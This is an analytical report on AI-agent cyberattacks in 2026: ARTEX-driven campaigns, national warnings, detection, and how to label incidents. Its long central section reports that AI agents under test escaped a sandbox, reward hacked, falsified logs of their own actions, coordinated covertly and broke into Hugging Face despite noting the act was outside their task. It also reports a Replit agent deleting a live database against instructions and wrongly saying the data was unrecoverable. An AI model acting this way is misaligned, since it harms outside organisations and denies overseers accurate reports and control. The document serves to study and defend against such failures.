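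The original alert overstated the best-known ARTEX case and has since been corrected. Even as corrected, the case is not harmless, because an intruder who changes an application's credentials can sometimes return after the owner has closed the first way in. EconoTimes reports concern that access could continue after disconnection.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the incident as part of a larger campaign by Storm-0940. Since September the group had broken into organisations in government, defence, energy, finance and other fields. Most of its attempts failed, but it gained lasting administrator-level access at what Microsoft called "many organizations".

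The ConnectWise attack made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, a widely noted speed that no person could match by typing but an ordinary script could. At that rate, an attacker could try each of 2,250 tenants once in about 47 seconds. Microsoft also counted more than 111,000 failed log-ons on 11 October alone, and nearly 98% of the activity returned a response that the account was locked. An agent that learned from its failures would presumably have stopped trying locked accounts.

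*AI, Scripts, Operator*, an analysis by Huntress, a security firm that had its own records of the attack, describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". Huntress considers this consistent with Microsoft's view that an AI agent drove the attack. Both can be true, because an agent can write and launch a script while a person decides what the agent should do next. But Huntress' description allows for a larger human role than phrases such as "machine speed" suggest.

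### The European Commission

On 19 November the European Commission confirmed an attack it had first noticed on 22 October. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name a tool. The news site POLITICO had reported that CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

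The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days. Staff had trouble with payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. The Commission had taken several services offline itself as a precaution, so much of the disruption may have come from these shutdowns rather than from the intruders. This matters for judging agents, because the length of the outage may reflect how long a careful organisation needs to check its systems more than how much damage the attackers could do.

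Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, but they had notified some affected individuals, so the intruders probably reached some personal data. Regnier knew of no ransom demand and said the investigation was still open.

The Commission said nothing publicly for four weeks and commented only after press reports. Regnier explained that publicity could weaken the defensive measures. If other victims reason the same way, the public learns of attacks late or not at all, and most cases known by early December would date from October or earlier.

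### American agencies

In late November, news emerged that the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies had suffered a breach. The intruders got into a system that searches public material, such as social media and commercial data, for intelligence. Some of the anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, linked the breach to ARTEX. An official at one of the agencies said the breach had not disrupted critical capabilities. The CIA declined to comment.

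Two other American breaches became public at about the same time. One affected the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police forces use to share information about suspects. President Trump appeared to confirm that breach in a television interview. The other was at the Department of Agriculture, where staff took some internal applications offline.

By 4 December officials had grown more confident that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of the breaches. Some officials and experts also thought such hackers had probably used ARTEX against the crime database and the Department of Agriculture. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, reports from a second New York Times article that it was still unclear how significant the breaches were.

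Suspicion of China at first rested partly on the use of ARTEX, which is weak evidence now that anyone can download the tool. By 24 November, programmers had made more than 6,900 copies of the English translation on GitHub alone. About 80% of the exposed consoles that Intezer found with a readable title were in Chinese, but people who don't speak Chinese can install the Chinese version, and most Chinese speakers don't work for a government. Officials may have better evidence that they have kept secret.

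Nobody has said whether any of these systems was old. The spy agencies' unclassified system fits the FBI's description of places that get less attention than an organisation's main applications, but a national crime database does not.

### Warnings from other governments

On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September, with incidents in several sectors, but did not quantify it. Some incidents caused downtime on internet-facing services, while others gave attackers a foothold for further work by agents. Martin reports that the NCSC regards ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and also names Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The agency blames the rise on the wide availability of such tools, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. It says basic controls would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

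On 26 November, Florian Schütz, the director of Switzerland's cyber agency, said in a broadcast interview that the agency had confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity and drinking water suppliers. Two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption. Small and medium-sized companies were also among the victims, as one would expect if AI agents make attacks cheap.

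Two days earlier, the same agency had written that AI agents had compromised the victims' systems in every case it knew of. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) notes that the agency never explained the change. The two statements could both be correct if the agency knew only of four successful attacks on Tuesday and had heard of a failed one by Thursday.

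Four of the five attempts succeeded, but this doesn't mean that 80% of all attempts do, because organisations often don't notice failed attacks and have little reason to report those they do notice. Microsoft's finding that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed is a better guide to the success rate, because Microsoft could see failed attempts on its own services.

The Swiss agency named ARTEX and a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, as examples of tools reachable over the internet. It did not say that attackers had used either in the five cases. It also found that the number of such tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October, though the number of tools may have little to do with the number of attacks.

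Italy's incident response team issued a bulletin in the same week about mass-compromise campaigns. In cases the team observed directly, agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours by combining flaws, configuration mistakes and stolen credentials. The direct observation makes the bulletin useful, but "a large number" could mean dozens or thousands. The bulletin names ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, as well as DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent with a mode for simulated attacks.

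CERT-In, India's national cyber-security response team, warned of AI-assisted attacks that led to unauthorised payments at banks, financial companies and firms that handle payments linked to the government. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers changed business records or approval relationships and then let the normal payment process run. The payment systems worked as designed and processed the records they received.

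This system was built on the assumption that only authorised people change its records. An up-to-date bank could be vulnerable to such an attack. CERT-In gave no sums, but the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre described unauthorised transactions of "multi-crore" value (a crore is ten million rupees). It traced the break-ins to unpatched software and badly configured servers, so the attackers seem to have got in through ordinary neglect before they exploited the assumption about who changes the records.

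It is less clear how much of this was done by agents. CERT-In described the payments as the result of AI-assisted attacks, a broad term that could cover a person who asked a chatbot for help. It reported agentic frameworks separately, after its own search for intruders in business, government and universities. Earlier in November, it blamed a group called Crafty Falcon for using ARTEX, PentAGI, CAIRN and CyberStrikeAI to attack financial firms. In an earlier campaign against Indian financial firms, it found that agents had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. Such comparisons with earlier attacks are rare in these notices and more informative than a speed alone, but CERT-In did not publish the cases behind this one.

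### How investigators recognise an agent

ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy of itself on the victim's machines, so investigators have to infer that an agent was involved. Some of their methods for doing this are much better than others.

As in the earlier cases, the best evidence comes from the attackers' servers. The FBI's analysis of which models attackers prefer draws on consoles that attackers controlled, and it cites one of the same sources for the South Korean thefts.

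Behaviour on the victim's network is weaker evidence. Sign-in attempts exactly one second apart suggest that no person is typing, but they don't distinguish an agent from a script. A better sign of an agent is that the intruder changes its method within seconds of meeting an unexpected obstacle, as the Italian team describes, because scripts can rarely do this.

Agencies also disagree about how visible agents are. The NCSC calls the current frameworks easy to detect. The Italian bulletin warns that each action, taken alone, looks like normal traffic. Amazon executives quoted in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) say that attackers can blend in even though their tools leave recognisable traces. These views are compatible if the quantity and order of actions reveal an agent. Defenders who examine requests one at a time, or who keep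 no records, would then miss it.

| Case | Who linked it to agents | Reported basis |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms | FBI, citing other research | Probably attackers' own consoles |
| ConnectWise | Microsoft | Internet addresses matching those of a group that uses ARTEX |
| European Commission | Its spokesperson, and CERT-EU according to POLITICO | None given |
| American spy agencies | Anonymous sources | None given |
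| Five Swiss cases | Swiss cyber agency | None given |

In the ConnectWise row, the matching addresses are decent evidence that Storm-0940 was responsible, but less direct evidence that it used ARTEX, because a group that uses ARTEX in one attack may carry out the next by hand. However, Microsoft states that the group used ARTEX against ConnectWise customers, and it had far more data than the addresses because it operated the service under attack.

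ABC News notes that people now use "ARTEX" as a name for the whole class of tools. A press report that names ARTEX based on an unnamed official's account could therefore be about PentAGI, or about a framework that an attacker wrote privately.

### How much people directed

The FBI writes that ARTEX needs minimal human interaction once someone has set the objective, though an attacker could supervise it much more closely. Amazon says the attacks it investigated ran with minimal human intervention. Huntress saw an operator steering the ConnectWise attack. Nobody has said publicly how often a person intervened in the European and Swiss cases.

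People seem to have chosen the aim in all of these attacks, so they are cases of misuse. The amount of human direction still matters to owners of weak systems, because it limits how many systems one attacker can break into. An attacker working 40 hours a week can manage ten break-ins if each needs four hours of attention, or 480 if each needs five minutes. The short reviews in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case suggest that five minutes is plausible. No government has published anything comparable for the attacks since August.

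### Missing totals

Switzerland's five cases are the only national count in these notices, and they include only attacks the agency knew about. The other governments describe a marked rise, a large number of systems or a variety of attackers.

A count of break-ins by agents would not show whether they added to the total or replaced attacks by people. Suppose a country records 1,000 break-ins in September, none by agents, and 1,000 in November, 200 of them by agents. Agents would then have replaced 200 attacks that people used to carry out by hand, and the country's weak systems would be no worse off. If the November total were 1,200, agents might have found 200 new victims. The NCSC's statement that AI-assisted attacks have risen would be true in both cases, but only the higher total would support the argument that agents endanger systems that used to be too much trouble to attack.

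Better detection could also explain part of the rise. Security firms learned to recognise ARTEX in the autumn, so they would have found more of it in November than in August even if attackers had used it equally often. But better detection cannot explain most of the rise, because new consoles went from fewer than ten a week to about a thousand. Researchers trying out a famous tool ran some of those consoles, but the thefts in South Korea and the access that Storm-0940 gained show that attackers ran others.

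Garrity counts the flaws that attackers exploit soon after publication, whatever tools they use, but the count ends just before the release of ARTEX. The same count for the second half of 2026 would be a fairer test than any of the official notices, although it would miss attackers who use a stolen password or enter a system that requires no login.

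## What have agents done with no attacker directing them?

Some agents have broken into systems that nobody told them to attack, and others, during ordinary work, have damaged systems they had permission to use. In the largest known break-in of this kind, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a control failure, meaning that an agent caused harm outside its permitted task because the people running it did not contain or supervise it adequately. In the attacks by criminals and spies that companies and governments have described, the attackers chose the aims, even when agents did nearly all the work.

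### What Hugging Face found

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that got in through a malicious dataset that made a server for processing uploaded data run the intruder's code. Over a weekend, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers. The company detected the intrusion through its AI-assisted monitoring and found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

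Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code, so the company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

On 27 July the company published a detailed reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. These averaged fewer than three a minute over four and a half days, compared with 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute in the ConnectWise attack. Most of the actions failed. Hugging Face thinks agents make a difference because they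 can test more routes into a system than a person can, and replace a failed route faster.

The count starts on 9 July, but the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from another computer that the agents had taken over first, so the total includes preparation as well as the attack. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was renting that computer and had left a program on it open to the internet without a login. The agents did not break into Modal's own systems.

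The agents gained broad access to Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that they ran code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its internal network and messaging system. They went from one server to administrator-level control in several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also proposed a change to a private code repository, but the change never took effect. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test they were taking. They also read some operational records about searches.

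The agents took little because their goal was narrow. A criminal with the same access could have looked for far more valuable data or tried to alter software that other companies download. The findings depend on which records survived. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that nothing left the network.

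### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its own models were responsible. It had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters it uses in its products.

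The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. Some of them also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. Once online, the agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published and used them as a starting point.

In its first statement, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The second model did most of the damage. A week later, OpenAI explained that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. According to the technical report, the prototype was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

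The July statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. There had also been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service so badly that it failed.

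OpenAI then found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw responsible and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Within about a day of the restart, agents found another way out.

The table below shows what each company knew and when it spoke. Most of it comes from OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's dates come from its own notice and Forlini's timeline.

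| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Unaware | Agents under test reach the internet without its knowledge |
| 11–13 July | Agents spread through its servers until it locks them out | Unaware |
| 16 July | Announces a break-in by an unknown AI system | Learns of the break-in from the announcement |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
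| 19 July | Still does not know which model was responsible | Receives an alert about agents on its own network |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced some of the stolen credentials | Realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | Works with OpenAI on the investigation | Admits responsibility in public |
| 27–29 July | Publishes its reconstruction | Adds details and announces an outside review |
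| 26 August | – | Publishes its technical report |

The accounts differ slightly on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On either date, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of the attack. It learned otherwise when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials the agents had stolen, and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own break-in.

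People disagree about whether to call this rogue AI or negligence, and some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. But OpenAI itself reported the missed signals, and it concedes that some of them could have led it to act earlier.

### What the outside investigators concluded

OpenAI also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone, but the agents used the software service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

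OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, only 6% found the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The agents on the board were not typical, however. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent must use does not allow a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Unlike agents with solvable tasks, those with impossible ones could not finish, so they kept looking for other ways to pass.

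Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Earlier, Hugging Face had believed they wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI's July statement agreed. But many of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by a shortcut. After reading a research paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw, and they hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool it.

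OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

The two accounts of the motive differ less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, with no wish to harm Hugging Face.

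This kind of cheating, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that complex reward hacking had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. The tendency to go outside the task therefore came partly from how OpenAI trained the model, so it may appear in other work that the same training affects.

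### Whether the agents recognised the limits

In the reasoning records that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the test target, "not HF infra". They usually went ahead anyway. These remarks count against Forlini's earlier suggestion, made in July, that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 records for this question, so it is unclear how common such remarks were among all 700 agents.

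A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Another found a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to use it that way, although it continued the intrusion. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agent had made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents seem to have been more careful to avoid causing damage than to avoid entering a network without permission. That probably reduced the harm to Hugging Face, but system owners cannot rely on agents to show the same restraint.

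Agents also, in effect, gave each other permission. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step, said it would proceed unless another agent objected, and went ahead when none did within about 40 seconds. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get results that might help the others. OpenAI lists this habit of adopting other agents' goals among the main causes of the incident.

The agents often collaborated clumsily, ignoring requests to pause, overwriting each other's work and spending long periods on theories that turned out to be wrong. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators the researchers had identified, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and nobody knows how much further it would have gone.

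### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their work. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and depended on the company for data. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. The investigation excluded OpenAI's response to the incident, its safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The researchers also could not run the research model that had done most of the damage.

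OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they chose some of their wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions.

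The largest problem was the amount of material. The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to read them. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an action it described was deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies by the reading agents but doubt they would have caught any.

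These limits affect some findings more than others. The findings about message board activity are fairly reliable, because the researchers estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They made this estimate by trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. The count of 1,200 agents is a little less certain, since it could be missing a few that posted rarely. The findings on motive depend much more on the AI readers' judgement. The researchers also cannot rule out that some agents falsified their records too well for anyone to notice.

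### Whether Hugging Face was designed for agents

Hugging Face is a poor example of a neglected system because it is modern, has a security team, and used its own AI to detect the intrusion. It also exists partly to process files and run code that strangers upload, so its designers had good reason to expect hostile material. Hugging Face says that AI platforms are uniquely exposed at this point. Hospital record systems and dam controllers do not normally accept programs from the public.

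In one respect, Hugging Face's defences did rely on attackers moving at human speed. A delay of a day or two in responding to an alert is less dangerous when an intruder takes weeks to move through a network than when it takes 13 hours. The agents did most of their damage on a Saturday and Sunday, and Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

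The route to Hugging Face also included ordinary weaknesses. The agents used an unprotected computer as a base, where anyone could reach the program running on it without logging in. The credentials they started with were already public. The software service inside OpenAI had a different weakness, which was that it did not keep its users apart. This matters little when the users are ordinary programs installing packages, but it let agents notice each other and start to cooperate. Of all the systems in the incident, this service best fits the description of one not designed for agents, even though OpenAI is one of the companies that know most about them.

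The case is therefore indirect evidence about older systems. If agents can break into a well-run technology company without anyone asking them to, a neglected network is unlikely to stop them. But they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held something useful for their test. Most small organisations hold nothing like that, although an agent looking for a base to work from might still use one of their unprotected computers.

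Stopping the agents did not remove everything they had stored in the software service. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator control. Agents also took over a group of OpenAI's research servers that day. Customer data was not affected.

### The same problem at a government institute

Four days after OpenAI's admission, agents in a test at AISI began acting against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes their actions as sustained, unsanctioned and directed at real people and organisations. According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July and none of the attempts succeeded.

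AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 may have made more of the runs, so its higher count does not show that it is more prone to this behaviour.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. Like OpenAI, it had also switched off some safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI identified another possible cause, that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. A human security tester would know without being told that attacking a stranger's computer is a crime.

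Clear instructions would probably help, but they did not stop every agent in OpenAI's test from breaking the rules. The agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. Some responded by looking for ways to hide what they had done.

Both incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards off, and most companies don't use agents that way. OpenAI says the monitoring in its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, and Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that an office assistant will attack other companies, but better evidence about agents that run without such monitoring, including many based on open-weight models.

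### Accidents during authorised work

An agent can do serious damage without breaking into anything. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and runs programs for its customers. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin managed to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

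Lemkin gave the instruction in a conversation, and it did not change the agent's permissions. A human programmer who is told that all changes must stop will usually leave the database alone, even with permission to delete it. Many organisations rely on this restraint without thinking about it. They give staff broader permissions than their work requires, because narrower ones take time to set up and most people are careful with a live database.

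The failure of OpenAI's software service on 4 July 2026 also began with a broad permission. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential so that they could install packages. This was convenient, but the service could not easily distinguish one agent's activity from another's or limit each agent separately. The service went down because of the amount of activity, which nobody had planned for. However, the agents had also taken control of the service by then, so the failure was not purely an accident of authorised use.

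In these cases, the agent has permission to do more than its task requires, it treats whatever blocks the task as a problem to solve, and nothing outside the agent checks a step that cannot be undone. The Replit agent could not have reached the live database without such broad permission, and a separate check would have given someone the chance to refuse the deletion. Lemkin recovered the data only because a usable copy existed, and the agent's account of the situation would have led him to give up.

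An agent with the same error rate as a person can cause more accidents because it acts more often. Suppose a clerk deletes 20 records a month and picks the wrong one once in every 1,000 deletions. The clerk will make about one mistake every four years. An agent with the same error rate that deletes 2,000 records a month will make two mistakes a month. A procedure for correcting rare mistakes by hand may not cope with two a month.

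Such accidents would probably do more harm on old systems. Many have no test copy where an agent could try a change first, and some cannot grant only part of an administrator's powers, so an owner may have to give an agent nearly full access or none. Neither Hugging Face nor Replit was running a legacy system, so these cases do not show how often such accidents happen on old ones.

The agent may also belong to a customer, who can now ask it to book a flight or change a reservation. The agent logs in to the company's website with the customer's password. It may open hundreds of pages to compare prices, and may accept a non-refundable fare that the customer would have refused. Some companies now bar customers' agents, as United Airlines did in November 2026. Such a rule gives a company grounds to close an account or refuse a claim, but it stops an agent only if the website can recognise one,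 and an agent that uses the customer's own browser and password can look much like the customer.

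## Does it matter what an incident is called?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, and people have argued since about what to call it. Some say an AI model was out of control, and others say the test was badly run. The label matters little for the security of an old server, which has the same weaknesses either way. It matters more for estimating how often such break-ins will happen and for deciding who should prevent them.

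### Four descriptions of one break-in

The most alarming description is that the model was out of control. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw the incident as the first real case of something AI researchers had long feared, and warns that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, reports that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, cited the incident as a reason to ban the development of superintelligent AI.

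Many security specialists saw a control failure instead. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected that OpenAI had made a mistake in building its sandbox, the isolated area for testing, and asked why any company would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. Both commented in July, when they had few details, but OpenAI's later technical report mostly supports them. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) finds a familiar design mistake in the shared software service that every agent could reach. Horatau points out that browser makers assume hostile code will eventually escape a sandbox, so they put further barriers behind it.

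The agents' abilities still matter, even if there was a design mistake. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that companies have run such tests for years, and that what changed is the power of the models. The same sandbox would presumably have contained a weaker model.

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* applies the lesson to every company that uses agents. Recorded Future, which sells information about cyber threats, accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but argues that OpenAI should then have compensated with stricter isolation and automatic shutdown. An ordinary business can make the same mistake by telling an agent to "resolve a customer issue" and giving it more access than the job needs. Recorded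 Future considers the business still accountable even though the agent chose what to do.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do what it was asked. He thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the model developed malicious goals of its own. Hobbhahn's argument is stronger, because some of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but Woodward is right that the agents got their goal from OpenAI's test.

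### Why the target is just as exposed

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that if an AI system is breaking into your servers, "you probably won't care in the moment whether it's sentient", and that where the idea came from is a secondary concern. Newton was replying to readers who said that language models have no intentions and that the model in this incident was only imitating hacker stories in its training data.

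Newton's remark is about how a victim would feel. More generally, what an incident is called doesn't affect whether an intruder can get in. At Hugging Face, the agents had to make a server run their code, find credentials and work out what those credentials gave them access to. Whether they could do this depended on their abilities and on what Hugging Face had left open. A court ruling that OpenAI had been careless would change neither. So another agent with the same abilities should be able to get into another system with the same weaknesses, whether it is cheating on a test or working for a criminal.

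Of the five popular descriptions, only "marketing stunt" would undermine this argument, because a break-in staged by OpenAI would reveal little about what agents can do. Newton rejects that description because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and attacked a partner in an incident that ended up with the police. Hugging Face's reconstruction from its own records is even stronger evidence against it. The other four descriptions are compatible with the agents having found their own way in.

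The argument's main weakness is that it relies so heavily on the word "same". Hundreds of agents with their safeguards off attacked Hugging Face together, and few attackers can match that. Hugging Face is also unusual in running code that strangers upload, so the break-in is weaker evidence about other kinds of organisation.

Later incidents reportedly involved institutions much less like Hugging Face. Four nonprofits sued five AI developers on 12 November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI models acting without human control tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits draw these allegations mostly from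 press reports. If they are accurate, the false report is the most unusual of the four, because it may not have required breaking into anything. Police forces invite tips from the public and expect each one to come from a person.

An intruder's goal also affects the damage, even if it does not affect how exposed the system is. The agents at Hugging Face took little because their goal was limited to their test. The goal may not matter to a victim during an attack, but it will matter afterwards, when someone has to work out what is missing.

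### How often to expect a break-in

An exposed system may still go for years without an attack. A simple product keeps the two questions apart:

expected break-ins = agent runs × share that attack an outside system × chance of success

An agent run is one agent working on one task. The agent may attack an outside system because it crosses its limits, as at Hugging Face, or because a person told it to. The table applies the product to one month, using only invented figures and assuming that the agents are equally capable. The last two columns give the results if every target were a neglected portal like the lettings agency's, where an attack has a 5% chance of success, or a well-kept system, where it has a 0.1% chance.

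| Who runs the agents | Runs | Share that attack | Attacks | Break-ins, neglected portals | Break-ins, well-kept systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices, for ordinary work | 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| AI developers, for hacking tests | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Criminals | 20,000 | 100% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

Whether an incident is called an accident, a control failure or a crime determines which row of the table it belongs to. The share of runs that attack varies by row, from one in a million to all of them. The chance of success here is the same in every row, because a portal with no working login is open to all three kinds of agent. An owner who brings a neglected portal up to the standard of a well-kept system cuts the expected break-ins fiftyfold in every row. If AI developers contained their hacking tests perfectly, they would prevent 50 break-ins, or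 about 5% of the total for neglected portals.

The proportions depend on the invented numbers. If developers ran ten million hacking tests a month and the same 1% got out, those tests would cause 5,000 break-ins at neglected portals, five times as many as the criminals cause. Control failures could become the larger problem simply because companies run more agents.

The label has some bearing on the chance of success. Criminals choose targets that suit their tools, whereas an agent cheating on a test goes wherever it expects to find the answers, even if that place is well defended. A company that notices its own agents misbehaving can also stop them partway, which a victim can't do to a criminal's agents. Differences like these might change a 5% chance of success to 2% or 10%, which is small compared with the millionfold range in the second factor.

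The product overcounts break-ins when agents cooperate. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and the result was one break-in, which would be counted many times if each agent were a separate attempt. It makes more sense to treat such a group as one run with a high chance of success.

Each of the four descriptions of the Hugging Face break-in can be put to the same test:

| Description | Target's exposure | Expected frequency | Who could have prevented it | Remedy it suggests |
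|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model out of control | Unchanged | Rises as models become more capable | The developer, by not building or running the model | Shut-off powers or a ban |
| Control failure | Unchanged | Depends on how well companies isolate tests | The team running the test | Better isolation and monitoring |
| Governance failure | Unchanged | Depends on how much access companies give agents | The managers who authorised the agents | Narrow permissions, and human approval for risky steps |
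| Program doing what it was set up to do | Unchanged | Depends on how often people set similar goals | Whoever set the goal | Clearer limits, and liability for whoever sets the goal |

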